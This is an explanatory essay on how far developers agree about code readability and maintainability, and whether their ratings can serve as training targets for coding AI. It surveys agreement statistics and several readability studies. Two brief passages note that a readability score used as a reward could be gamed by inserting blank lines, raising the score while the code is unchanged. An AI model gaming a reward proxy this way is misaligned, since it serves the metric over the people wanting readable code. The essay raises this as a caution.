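# Do expert developers agree on code quality well enough to train AI on their judgments?

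## What agreement means and what training needs

Code quality is how easily people can read, understand, change and extend code, apart from whether it gives correct output. Software teams judge it every day, mostly in code review, where one developer reads another's change before it becomes part of the codebase. Companies now use such judgments to train AI systems that write code. OpenAI (2025), for example, said it trained codex-1, the model behind its coding agent Codex, to mirror human style and the preferences people show in pull requests, which are proposed code changes submitted for review. Whether such training has a sound basis depends partly on whether developers who look at the same code agree about its quality.

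### Two functions that both work

Both Python functions below take a list of users and return the active users' email addresses in lower case, without duplicates, and in alphabetical order.

```python
def active_emails(users):
    return sorted({u.email.lower() for u in users if u.active and u.email})
```

```python
def active_emails(users):
    emails = set()
    for user in users:
        if not user.active:
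            continue
        if not user.email:
            continue
        emails.add(user.email.lower())
    return sorted(emails)
```

Both functions above return the same list when given an inactive user, a user with no address and two users whose addresses differ only in capitalization. A test, which is a short program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one, can check this. It would catch a version that didn't convert addresses to lower case and so listed one person twice, but no test of the output can distinguish these two functions.

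Developers can still rank them. One reader, used to this kind of one-line Python, prefers the short version for its readability, which is a person's judgment of how easy code is to read and understand. This reader takes it in at a glance and may feel that the long version takes eight lines to express one idea. Another reader prefers the long version for its maintainability, which is how little effort future changes will take. Each rule has its own lines, so next month's rule about bounced addresses can go in without touching the others. Both preferences are reasonable, and such a preference between solutions that both work is a matter of taste. The judgment about maintainability is also partly a prediction, which somebody could check by timing people while they add the new rule.

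Where tests exist, they are a more dependable reward than expert judgments. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of how researchers reward models for programming work, recommends relying on the results of running the code wherever possible and using preferences for secondary goals. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes tests as needing few resources to run and being fairly hard to game, but covering only a small part of what a user wants. Human expert review covers far more of it but does not scale. Training on judgments is an attempt to extend limited expert review to more code than any expert could read.

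### From a judgment to a training target

A training target is the judgment or example that a model learns to reproduce or score well on. A developer's opinion of the two functions can become a training target in several ways.

The simplest training method is imitation. Someone picks out code worth copying, such as changes that a respected project accepted, and the model learns to predict that code piece by piece. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a model trained this way learns a specific response, whereas training on comparisons also teaches it which responses to avoid.

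A preference pair consists of two solutions to one task and a record of which one a rater preferred. Some teams ask raters to compare the solutions directly, and others ask them to score each one from 1 to 5. According to Lambert, the most common practice is then to record only which solution was preferred, and not how strongly, so a 5 against a 2 and a 4 against a 3 both become "chosen" and "rejected".

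A reward model learns from many such judgments to score any solution. Reinforcement learning then uses those scores to train another model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Reward models usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the probability that a rater prefers solution A to solution B at 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two solutions' scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's score is 2 points higher, it is about 88%.

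A rubric is a written list of criteria against which a person or a model grades code. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had a language model grade responses to medical and scientific questions by answering yes or no on each criterion, and used the weighted share of criteria met as the reward. With weights of 1.0 for clear names, 0.7 for no duplicated logic and 0.3 for useful comments, code that fails only on duplication would earn 1.3/2.0, or 0.65.

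Each method needs somebody to settle disagreements. With imitation, whoever selects the examples has already settled them. With rubrics, whoever writes the criteria and weights settles them, and a single model then usually does the grading. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that researchers treated this choice as a fixed implementation detail. For preference pairs, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes majority voting as standard, though a reward model may then favor the winning response about as strongly when the raters were split as when they were unanimous. The vote produces a consensus label, a single label computed from several raters' differing labels.

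### Measuring agreement

Suppose that two reviewers each label the same 100 snippets of code as good or bad, with these results:

| | Reviewer B: good | Reviewer B: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: good | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Reviewer A: bad | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The two reviewers give the same label to 70 of the 100 snippets, so their raw agreement is 70%. Chance alone could produce most of that agreement, because each reviewer says "good" three times out of four. Two people who labeled the snippets without reading them, each saying "good" at random 75% of the time, would on average both say "good" on 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of the snippets and both say "bad" on 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%, for a total agreement of 62.5%.

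Cohen's kappa measures how far the real reviewers got beyond that point, as a share of the distance they could have gone:

κ = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.20

Kappa measures how far raters agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, find it more intuitive to think in terms of disagreement. The reviewers disagree on 30% of the snippets, compared with 37.5% expected by chance, so they disagree four fifths as often as they would by chance.

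The 70% agreement is also uneven. When one reviewer says "good", the other agrees 80% of the time, but when one says "bad", the other agrees only 40% of the time. The 40% is the relevant figure if the purpose is to find bad code.

Kappa depends on the snippets as well as on the reviewers. If the same pair had agreed on 35 good snippets and 35 bad ones and disagreed on the other 30 in the same way as before, raw agreement would still be 70%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.40. Vanbelle and colleagues point out that when nearly all the items in a sample are alike, kappa can be near 0 even though raters agree on 85% of them. So a low kappa may mean that reviewers cannot tell good code from bad, or that the sample contained very little bad code.

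Many studies use a five-point scale, on which plain kappa treats ratings of 4 and 5 as just as large a disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Linear weights give three quarters of full credit for a one-point gap and none for a four-point gap. Quadratic weights, which square the gap, give fifteen sixteenths of full credit for a one-point gap.

Krippendorff's alpha, like Cohen's kappa, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Kappa calculates chance disagreement from each rater's own label frequencies, which accounts for one reviewer being harsher than another, whereas alpha pools all raters' labels and adds a small correction for sample size. For the two reviewers above, alpha is 0.204, practically the same as kappa. Researchers tend to choose alpha because it works with any number of raters, missing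 data and ordered scales.

Rank correlation measures how closely two raters agree on the order of the snippets, whatever scores they give. If one reviewer scores three snippets 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, their raw agreement is zero but their rank correlation (Spearman's is the best known) is a perfect 1. Rank correlation therefore suits training on preference pairs, where only the order counts.

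The choice among these measures greatly affects how strong agreement appears. In *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, Buse and Weimer asked 120 students to rate 100 short pieces of Java from 1 to 5, then compared each student's ratings with the pooled ratings of the whole group. Average agreement was 0.18 by Cohen's kappa, 0.33 by weighted kappa and 0.55 by Spearman's correlation, all from the same 12,000 ratings. Buse and Weimer chose Spearman's as their main measure, in part because it seemed to capture the most agreement. It suits their data because they gave the students no precise guidance on scoring.

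Small studies need further caution. Vanbelle and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which five obstetricians sort 20 fetal heart traces into normal and abnormal. Kappa across all pairs is 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.67, so agreement could be anywhere from poor to fairly good. One of the five calls traces abnormal nearly twice as often as the others, and without that obstetrician kappa rises to 0.75.

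### Why weak agreement can still be enough

The average of several reviewers' ratings is much more reliable than one reviewer's rating, so collecting more opinions can help compensate for low agreement, such as a kappa of 0.20 between two reviewers.

Think of each rating as the sum of a part that all raters share, because they respond to the same thing in the code, and a part peculiar to one rater on one occasion. Say that the shared part has a variance of 1 across snippets and the individual part a variance of 4. The shared part then makes up one fifth of the variation in a single person's ratings, and this fraction, 0.2, is the single-rater reliability r. Now average five raters. The shared part stays as it was, while the individual parts partly cancel and their variance drops from 4 to 0.8, so the shared part makes up 1/1.8 of the variation, or 0.56. With twenty raters it makes up 1/1.2,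 or 0.83. The general rule for k raters is the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists have used since 1910 to work out how long a test has to be:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Reaching a reliability of 0.9 from the same starting point would take 36 raters. Kappa can roughly stand in for r here. Vanbelle and colleagues explain that in samples of more than about 20 items, kappa comes very close to the intraclass correlation, a standard measure of reliability, if one treats "good" and "bad" as numbers.

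The effect shows up in real ratings of code. R-bloggers' *Agreement between code readability ratings given by students* reanalyzes the ratings that Buse and Weimer collected. The average Spearman correlation between two randomly chosen students was about 0.33 for second-year students and about 0.37 for third- and fourth-year students. When each group's ratings were combined into a single ranking, the two rankings agreed much more closely, with a correlation of 0.82 by Kendall's tau, a measure that usually gives lower values than Spearman's.

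Training does not always require many ratings of each snippet, either. When a model trains on thousands of pairs, each judged by one person, some of the raters' individual quirks average out because they don't form a consistent pattern. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites proposals that models can learn from such noisy labels and may even outperform models trained on cleaner ones. Grading is more demanding, because a benchmark that marks one particular solution as better than another needs a dependable label for that solution.

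All this assumes that the raters are measuring one thing on one shared scale and that their errors are independent. Judgments of code can violate both assumptions. Suppose that 70% of developers firmly prefer the long version of the email function and 30% firmly prefer the short one. The formula counts the minority's preference as error. Adding raters makes it more certain that the long version will get the higher average rating, but 30% of developers will still prefer the short one.

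Raters' errors are not independent when the raters share a prejudice. Suppose a tenth of the variation in individual ratings reflects real quality, another tenth reflects a liking for short code that all the raters picked up in the same courses, and the rest is individual noise. Two raters' scores still correlate at 0.2, and the average of twenty raters' scores still has a reliability of 0.83. But half of the variation they share comes from the prejudice, and adding more raters from the same courses won't remove it.

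### Four reasons for disagreement

Whether averaging is right depends on why the raters differ. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on data labeling and interviewed ten researchers who had done it. They sort labeling problems by source because each source needs a different fix. Sandri and colleagues made a similar division for offensive language in 2023, cited in *Beyond Consensus* (2026). Their four categories also apply to code: sloppy labeling, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity.

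Carelessness is the easiest source of disagreement to deal with. A tired rater might give everything a 4, or mark down a long function without reading it. A team can retrain such raters, give them feedback or drop them, and averaging scores across raters removes much of the remaining error.

A vague question produces disagreement even among careful people. Asked "Which function is better?", one rater may judge how quickly the code can be read while another judges how easily it can be changed. The remedy is to say in the question what the code should be better for. Buse and Weimer deliberately left readability undefined because they wanted the students' unguided notions of it. That was sensible for finding out whether a common intuition exists, but some of the disagreement in their data may come from students who understood the word differently.

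Raters may also lack context. Which of the two email functions is better may depend on the rest of the project, or on whether the rule about bounced addresses will really be added, and a rater who sees only the function has to guess. The team then has to supply the missing context or throw the item out, because rewording the question won't help. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) reports that labeling tasks often come with minimal context, and cites a 2023 survey in which more than half of the annotators wanted more. In programming, *The Verification Horizon* describes tasks built from real pull requests, where the written task leaves out much of the context. The true intent may depend on offline discussions, the project's conventions, or what its maintainers (the developers with authority to accept changes) expect.

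When careful raters with a clear question and full context still differ, they have a real difference in taste. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) reserves the word "noise" for mistakes and faulty methods, and argues that teams should record and study disagreement that comes from people's own beliefs and experience. Harvey and colleagues suggest clearer instructions for this case too. For example, if a house style tells all the raters to prefer explicit loops, they will agree more. But then whoever wrote the style guide has decided the matter, and the raters' agreement is only evidence that they can follow instructions.

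Outside programming, differences in taste can explain more disagreement than carelessness does. Zhang and colleagues examined two collections of preference pairs about chatbot answers. Raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other, with weighted kappas of 0.27 and 0.39. The researchers sorted samples of the disagreements by hand, allowing more than one cause for each. Different tastes about length played a part in 38% and 44% of them, and an underspecified request in about a fifth. Errors in the answers, which some raters may have missed or weighed differently, played a part in 14% and 24%. The proportions could be quite different for developers judging code.

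Asking the same person again some weeks later is a cheap check that helps tell carelessness from taste, because careless raters contradict themselves more often than raters with settled tastes. Researchers rarely do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count by other researchers in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics reported such a repeat. The students who rated Java snippets never saw the same snippet twice, as R-bloggers notes, so their consistency is unknown. Misjudging the cause of disagreement can also cost raters money. In another study that Harvey and colleagues discuss, some annotation managers took widespread disagreement for error and refused to pay large numbers of workers, although the instructions or the data were more likely at fault.

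### Agreeing and being wrong

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if that result is correct. Harvey and colleagues argue that data labelers habitually mistake reliability for validity, and that annotators may agree with each other because they all misread the concept in the same way. Several of the researchers they interviewed knew this but aimed for high agreement anyway, because outsiders expect it.

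How much this matters depends on what the raters are judging. Buse and Weimer define readability as a human judgment, so if nearly all developers find a function easy to read, they can hardly be wrong. A maintainability rating, however, is a prediction about future work on the code. Ten reviewers might all call the short email function more maintainable than the long one, yet ten other developers might make more mistakes when adding the new rule to the short one. The reviewers' unanimous ratings would then be wrong, and detecting the error would require a separate measure, such as working time, mistakes or later defects.

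Anyone who proposes to train a model on developers' judgments should therefore know how far the raters agree beyond chance, whether a model can learn the part they share, and who the raters were. The last question is easy to overlook because an average doesn't show who gave the ratings. Harvey and colleagues list the rater's identity as a separate source of trouble when labels come from outside the group whose judgment the team wanted. The 120 raters in the Java study were students at the University of Virginia, 80 of them in first- or second-year courses, and a post on R-bloggers calls for repeating the experiment with professional developers.

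## Readability ratings by students and working developers

Buse and Weimer collected their ratings in the fall of 2008, and researchers were still using them in 2025 to build and test automatic readability scores. The ratings show how far people agree, and they are also an early example of human judgments of code being used to train a model.

### What the students rated

Buse and Weimer wanted ratings of the code's surface features, separate from what the program does. They used a tool to cut 100 snippets from five open-source Java programs. Each snippet contained three consecutive simple statements, such as assignments, function calls or returns, along with any comments, blank lines and loop or condition headers around them. The snippets averaged 7.7 lines, and some ended before their closing brackets.

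The 120 students all saw the snippets in the same order on a web page and rated each one by clicking a button from 1 (less readable) to 5 (more readable). The only instruction behind a help link was to use their own judgment. They could skip a snippet but did so only 15 times in 12,000. The fifty students who started earliest earned $10 and the rest earned $5, so nobody gained by rushing through the ratings.

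The students disagreed sharply about some snippets. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2025) reprints a four-line fragment, with names like `xsp` and `jj_scanpos`, that some students rated 5 and others 1. Vitale and colleagues suspect that some raters liked its brevity, while others marked it down for its missing indentation and cryptic names.

Among undergraduates, agreement rose with years of study. The average Spearman correlation between a student's ratings and those of their year group was below 0.5 for first-year students and about 0.6 for third- and fourth-year students. The ten graduate students did not follow this trend, which Buse and Weimer suggest may be because they came from more varied backgrounds or had more sophisticated opinions. Older undergraduates may have agreed more because they had become better at noticing what makes code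 hard to read, or because several years of courses in one department had given them the same habits.

### From ratings to an automatic score

Buse and Weimer then built a model that scores the readability of any Java code. They first averaged the 120 ratings of each snippet. The averages formed two clusters, so Buse and Weimer labeled snippets with an average below 3.14 "less readable" and the others "more readable". These consensus labels discard a good deal of information, since a snippet that averaged 3.1 gets the same label as one that averaged 1.5.

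Next they described each snippet with 25 numbers that a computer can calculate without interpreting what the code does. These features include the average and maximum line length, the number of identifiers (names of variables, functions and so on) per line, the number of comments and blank lines, and how often the most common character appears.

Buse and Weimer then used the numbers to train classifiers, which are programs that learn to assign labels from examples, to tell the two groups apart. They tried ten kinds, training each on 90 snippets and testing it on the other 10, and repeated this with different splits until they had tested every snippet. The best classifiers labeled 75% to 80% of the snippets correctly.

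With 25 features and only 100 snippets, a classifier might find patterns in noise, so Buse and Weimer repeated the training with random labels. They compared the results by F-measure, which combines the share of snippets the classifier calls "more readable" that actually have that label with the share of snippets with that label that it finds. A perfect score is 1. No classifier got above 0.61 with random labels, while several got above 0.8 with the real ones. For the final model, they chose a Bayesian classifier, which uses the features to calculate the probability that a snippet belongs to the "more readable" group and takes that probability as its readability score.

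The most informative features were the number of identifiers per line and line length, and higher values of either lower the score. Comments had a third of the predictive power of identifiers per line, and average identifier length had none. Blank lines raise the score. Buse and Weimer warn against treating this as advice, because inserting five blank lines after every line of code would not necessarily make it more readable. Reinforcement learning with this score as the reward could still push a model to add blank lines this way.

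### Does the score beat a human?

Buse and Weimer say that their model is "just as good" as a human, and in their summary that it is better than a human on average. They base this on how closely the model and the students each matched the group's pooled ratings:

| Measure of agreement with the group | Average student | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.33 | 0.27 |
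| Kendall's tau | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Pearson's correlation | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.55 | 0.71 |

The model does better on the three correlations and worse on the two kappas. The correlations are the fairer test, because kappa requires matching scores on the 1-to-5 scale, which the model never learned to produce. But they aren't entirely fair either, because they compare one student's idiosyncratic ratings with the average of 120 people's ratings, while the model learned from labels based on that average.

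If ratings consist of a shared and an individual part, the correlation between two raters is roughly the square of one rater's correlation with a large group's average. Squaring Buse and Weimer's published figure of 0.55 gives an estimate of 0.30, which they don't report themselves. This is close to the 0.33 and 0.37 for pairs of students in the R-bloggers reanalysis.

By the same reasoning, the average of two students' ratings should correlate with the group's ratings at about 0.68, and the average of three students' at about 0.75. The model, at 0.71, falls between them. It should also predict a single student's ratings slightly better than another student's ratings would, with a correlation of about 0.39 (0.71 × 0.55) against 0.30, provided that its errors are unrelated to that student's quirks. So the claim that the model beats the average human is right in a narrow sense. But a correlation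 of 0.71 accounts for only half of the variation in the group's ratings. The average of 120 students contains very little noise, so most of the other half reflects agreement among the students that the model misses.

### Low scores and bugs

To test whether their score relates to anything besides opinions, Buse and Weimer applied it to the functions of 15 open-source Java programs totaling more than 2.2 million lines of code. They checked whether low-scoring functions were more likely to draw a warning from FindBugs, a tool that looks for probable bugs, and more likely to change before the next release. For the 12 programs with enough recorded history, they also checked whether these functions were more likely to contain a line last edited in a change whose description mentioned a bug.

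The average F-measures were 0.62, 0.63 and 0.65. For the FindBugs test, Buse and Weimer used equal numbers of functions with and without warnings, so flagging every function would have scored 0.67, higher than the model. Precision and recall are more informative separately. About 90% of the functions that the model flagged had the problem in question (precision), but it flagged only about half of the functions that had it (recall).

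Function length may explain part of this connection. A longer function has more places for a bug and more lines that someone might edit, and Buse and Weimer's tests did not compare functions of equal length. Buse and Weimer chose features they expected to be independent of length, but Posnett, Hindle and Devanbu found in *A Simpler Model of Software Readability* (2011) that several of these features increase with length. In one large program, a classifier using Buse and Weimer's features labeled every function longer than about 200 lines as less readable.

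Buse and Weimer also followed several programs over time. In most of them, readability and the density of FindBugs warnings stayed fairly flat. The exception was jUnit, a tool for testing Java programs, whose developers had redesigned the way other programs use it. The share of its functions with a readability score below 0.5 rose from 58.9% to 71.4%, and the density of warnings rose too. This fits the idea that less readable code has more bugs, but the major redesign could have caused both changes.

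### Later models and the same few snippets

Posnett and colleagues thought 25 features were far too many. By a common rule of thumb, a statistical model needs 10 to 20 examples for each feature, so 100 snippets can support only 5 to 10 features. They got better results with three features on the same snippets and ratings.

Their features are the number of lines, the Halstead volume and the entropy of the characters. Halstead volume, a measure from 1977, is N × log₂(n), where N is the total number of operators and operands in the code (roughly, its symbols and names) and n is the number of different ones. Entropy is higher when the text uses many different characters about equally often. The probability that a snippet is "more readable" is 1/(1 + e^−z), where

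z = 8.87 − 0.033 × volume + 0.40 × lines − 1.5 × entropy

Suppose an eight-line snippet has 40 operators and operands, 20 of them different, and an entropy of 4.5 bits. Its volume is 173, z is about −0.4, and the probability is 40%. Two extra blank lines would add 0.8 to z and raise the probability to 60%, if the entropy stays about the same. The snippet would then count as more readable, although its code has not changed. Posnett and colleagues do not claim that their formula captures the essence of readability, or that people can apply it blindly to any code.

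For *A General Software Readability Model*, Dorn collected new ratings on a much larger scale, recruiting people through an online programming course and Reddit. In all, 5,468 people rated at least one code sample. Of these, 1,808 reported more than a year of work in industry and 1,091 more than five years. Each person saw 20 of the 360 samples, which were about 10 to 50 lines long and came from programs in Java, Python and CUDA, a language for programming graphics chips.

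This larger and more experienced group agreed about as well as the Virginia students. Individual raters' Spearman correlations with the mean ratings averaged 0.51, with a median of 0.55. By the same estimate as before, two raters' scores would correlate with each other at only about 0.26 to 0.30.

The scores from Buse and Weimer's published model correlated only weakly (0.31) with the mean ratings of the new samples. Dorn gives two examples of code it misjudged. Two thirds of the raters gave a 4 or 5 to a series of short Python functions with the same regular shape, but the model scored it 0%. Two thirds gave a 1 or 2 to a CUDA fragment that was largely commented-out code, and the model scored it 94%.

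Dorn's own model reached 0.72. It has features for English words in names and for visual regularity, such as smooth changes in indentation, symbols that line up in columns and the size of the colored blocks that a code editor displays. These features explain only part of the improvement, because much of the original model's failure came from training it on short Java snippets and student ratings. When Dorn retrained a model with Buse and Weimer's features on the new ratings, it came within 5% of Dorn's model across all samples, though it was 16% to 26% behind on individual languages.

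Line length was the best predictor of readability ratings both for raters with at least five years in industry and for those with a mainly academic background, but whitespace played a significant role only for the industry group. A model trained on students' ratings could therefore miss the importance of whitespace to experienced developers.

Dorn also repeated the FindBugs test on ten Java programs. On average, 13.1% of the functions with low readability scores had warnings, compared with 8.5% of those with high scores. But in two of the programs, the more readable functions had more warnings.

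In *A Comprehensive Model for Code Readability* (2017), Scalabrino, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues added features based on the words in the code, such as whether names consist of dictionary words and whether comments share vocabulary with the code they describe. They had nine computer science students rate 200 Java functions and combined these ratings with the two earlier collections. Their model has 104 features and a reported accuracy of 85%. In 2022 Mi and colleagues reported 85.3% accuracy for a neural network that learned its own features from the same three collections.

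Reported accuracy rose from about 80% to about 85% in 14 years, but researchers kept training and testing on the same few hundred snippets. These results therefore do not show how well the models would do on newer code rated by different people. Only Dorn's collection includes ratings from many working developers.

### A survey of 390 programmers

Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, ran that test in *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024). They wanted to know whether existing readability models could help train AI coding assistants to write readable code. They had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, by now a very old model, write Java programs that solve small puzzles, and kept 120 that worked and had no more than 50 lines.

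The researchers also tried to give all the raters the same idea of readability. In interviews, they showed 15 Java developers three snippets at a time and asked which two were most alike and what set the third apart. They used the answers to identify 12 aspects of readable code, including naming, nesting, length and how clear the code's goal is. The 390 programmers in the main survey scored each snippet on these aspects and gave a yes-or-no answer on whether it was readable. Most of them worked as developers or software engineers, and 142 had more than ten years of experience.

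Agreement on the yes-or-no question was very low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.14. It was 0.04 among beginners, 0.10 among intermediate programmers and 0.16 among advanced ones. Buse and Weimer thought raters might agree much more if they had a list of factors to consider. Sergeyuk and colleagues gave programmers such a list, but the programmers still did not agree well.

The low alpha partly reflects how many of the snippets were readable. Most raters found 93 snippets readable and 16 unreadable, while the other 11 had no clear majority. Because one answer was so common, programmers would often agree by chance, and alpha corrects for this. If three quarters of all the answers were "yes", for example, an alpha of 0.14 would mean that two programmers gave the same answer about 68% of the time, compared with 62.5% by chance.

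Agreement rose with experience, as Buse and Weimer also found among undergraduates, but the evidence for the rise is thin. Only 36 people called themselves beginners, and the average participant rated seven snippets, so beginners supplied about two ratings per snippet. Sergeyuk and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Agreement was poor even among advanced programmers.

Majority opinion was more reliable than individual opinion. The 390 participants rated seven snippets each, so a snippet received about 23 answers on average. If the reliability of a single answer is 0.14, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.79 for the average of 23. The majority labels are therefore usable for testing the older models, although reducing each average to a yes or no loses some precision.

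Most of the models' ratings had almost no correlation with the programmers' majority labels. The correlations were between −0.04 and 0.04 for the models of Posnett, Dorn and Mi, and 0.33 for Scalabrino and colleagues' model. Posnett's model called 118 of the 120 snippets readable, and the programmers disagreed with it about the other two. This is a rough test because so few snippets were unreadable, and the puzzle programs also differ from the open-source code used to build the older models. Still, using those models as rewards for an AI coding assistant would have rewarded something other than what these programmers meant by readable.

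### Ten developers at one company

A follow-up study, *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues, 2024), produced a result that looks very different. Ten Java developers at JetBrains rated 30 of the AI-written snippets. Their intraclass correlation for readability was 0.78, which the researchers describe as good agreement. For most of the individual aspects it was between 0.67 and 0.81, but it was 0.53 for whether the code follows familiar patterns and about zero for visual balance, a question that participants seem to have found unclear.

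Sergeyuk and colleagues think the developers agreed more mainly because of their shared background. All ten had worked on the same codebase, whereas the 390 survey participants came from many companies. This is plausible, since colleagues review each other's changes and follow the same conventions. Length of experience is a less likely explanation, because it ranged from one or two years for two of the developers to more than ten years for four others.

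But the two studies also collected their ratings differently. The survey participants had to choose between yes and no, so two people with nearly the same lukewarm opinion of a snippet could be counted as disagreeing completely. The ten developers used a five-point scale, where ratings of 3 and 4 count as a small disagreement. All ten also rated all 30 snippets, so harsh rating can be separated from real disagreement about the code. In the survey, a different set of people rated each snippet, so a harsh rater's answers added to the disagreement. Sergeyuk and colleagues suspect that the missing ratings also lowered alpha. But alpha can handle missing ratings, so they more likely made the result less precise than lowered it.

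The biggest uncertainty is what the 0.78 refers to. Researchers can calculate an intraclass correlation for one rater's scores or for the average of all the raters' scores, and Sergeyuk and colleagues don't state which they did. If 0.78 is the figure for a single developer, these colleagues agreed far better than any other group of raters described so far. If it is the figure for the average of ten, the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse gives the value for a single developer:

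0.78 / (10 − 9 × 0.78) = 0.26

That would be no better than the estimates for Virginia students and Dorn's online volunteers. It would also be imprecise, because with only 30 snippets the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.15 to 0.42.

Even on the more favorable reading, the ratings of ten people from one company show only that strong agreement is possible within a particular team. Sergeyuk and colleagues treated the ten developers as a fixed group, not a random sample, so the coefficient describes only those ten. To show that a shared codebase causes the agreement, researchers would also need developers from different companies to rate the same 30 snippets on the same scale. If the shared codebase is the cause, a company could train a model on its own developers' ratings with some confidence, but the model might not suit developers elsewhere.

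### Predicting one person's ratings

If developers have different but stable tastes, a model might do better by learning each person's taste separately. Vitale and colleagues tried this with the Virginia ratings and those of Scalabrino's nine students, the two collections in which every rater had scored every snippet. They labeled scores of 1 and 2 "unreadable", 3 "neutral", and 4 and 5 "readable", then tried to predict each rater's labels.

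They first calculated how well a model could do if it gave each snippet the same label for everybody. An ideal model of this kind, which always chose the most common label for a snippet, would have an average F-measure of only 0.39 on the Virginia ratings and 0.53 on the other collection. It would find fewer than half of the snippets that a given person considered unreadable. No model that gives everybody the same label could do better than this, but personal models might.

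Vitale and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for the personal models. They put three of a person's own ratings into the prompt and asked the model to label other snippets as that person would. They assumed that a busy developer would be willing to rate about three snippets. They tried three ways of choosing the examples: taking the snippets on which other raters disagreed most, taking the most disputed snippet for each of the three labels, and picking at random. The second method is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the person's ratings in advance, but it tested whether better examples would help.

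None of these methods beat Scalabrino and colleagues' older feature-based model, which was trained on other people's ratings and used no information about the individual. On the nine students' ratings, GPT-4o had an average F-measure of 0.38 with any of the three selections, and the feature-based model had 0.39. On the Virginia ratings, GPT-4o had 0.34 or 0.35 and the feature-based model had 0.37. The gap was much larger in identifying snippets that a Virginia student considered unreadable, where GPT-4o scored at most 0.23 and the feature-based model scored 0.46 or 0.47.

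This is a limited test of personalization. The feature-based model was trained on many people's ratings, while GPT-4o had only three examples and its general knowledge. Vitale and colleagues suggest training a language model on the group's ratings first and then adding personal examples. The result also doesn't show how well the much stronger models of late 2026 would do, or whether 30 examples would work better than three.

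The ratings themselves may be part of the problem. Vitale and colleagues drew 384 random pairs of snippets from each collection, along with one rater's scores for both snippets in each pair. Two of the researchers independently judged whether anything in the code could explain the two scores, even a reason they would reject, and a third settled their disagreements. They found no possible explanation for 32% of the pairs in the Virginia collection and 23% in the other.

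If about a third of a person's ratings are inconsistent with their other ratings, three examples reveal very little about their taste. Random inconsistency distorts a group average much less, so the same set of ratings can be good enough to train a general model but too noisy to train a personal one.

However, the 32% measures carelessness only indirectly. A student may have had a reason the researchers didn't think of. The standard was also strict. In the example Vitale and colleagues print, the student called one snippet neutral and a similar one readable, which may be a difference of a single point on the original scale. Asking people to rate the same code twice is a more direct test.

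### Grading the same program twice

*How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (Messer, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at King's College London that included such a test. The researchers hired 28 students, from third-year undergraduates to doctoral students, to grade first-year Java assignments. All had at least three years of programming experience, and 25 had more than five, but 21 had never graded before. The students worked in seven groups of four, and everyone in a group graded the same 40 programs.

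The assignment was to extend a predator-prey simulation. The first-year students wrote whole programs and had some freedom in designing them, which made their work much closer to real software than a seven-line snippet. The assessors graded each program separately for correctness, elegance, readability and documentation, from F to A++, using the rubric that the university had used for the course.

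The average alpha across the seven groups was 0.22 for correctness, 0.10 for elegance and 0.05 for both readability and documentation. A common rubric was not enough to make the assessors agree. The rubric was vague in places, especially for the middle grades. For example, a D in readability was for programs with more than two issues that make them hard to understand, but the assessors had to decide for themselves what counts as an issue.

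Agreement looks much better when measured with Gwet's AC2, which Messer and colleagues also calculated. AC2 assumes less chance agreement than alpha does when most ratings fall into a few categories, as they did here, with only about 10% of grades below B−. The average AC2 for readability was 0.64, compared with an alpha of 0.05 for the same grades. Assessors often gave similar grades because they gave nearly every program a good grade, but they hardly agreed on which programs were more readable than others. The low alpha is more relevant for training on preference pairs.

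The written feedback shows how some of the differences arose. One program received a C, a B−, an A− and an A++ for elegance. The assessor who gave the C complained of repetitive code that the student should have moved to a shared place, while the one who gave the A− called the work solid. Another program received grades from D to A+ for correctness. It opened three windows, one of which did nothing visible. Two assessors penalized this heavily, while the other two gave more weight to the extra features the student had added.

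Messer and colleagues tested whether assessors would grade the same program the same way twice by putting one program from the first batch of 20 into the second batch, which the assessors graded after a two-week break. Six of the 28 assessors noticed the repeat. Of the 22 who did not, only one repeated all four grades. The average change was 1.8 steps on the 14-step scale for correctness, 1.3 for elegance, 1.4 for readability and 1.6 for documentation. In interviews, 24 of the 28 said they had graded consistently.

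Messer and colleagues suggest that assessors regraded elegance and readability more consistently than correctness because experienced programmers have settled preferences about style. If so, much of the disagreement between assessors would reflect differences in taste. But each person regraded only one program, too few to calculate a reliability coefficient. Grades were also bunched near the top of the scale, so even two unrelated grades from the same person would often have been only a step or two apart. To separate taste from inconsistency, researchers would need each person to rate more programs twice, using programs that vary more in quality.

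## Seventy professionals rate the maintainability of Java classes

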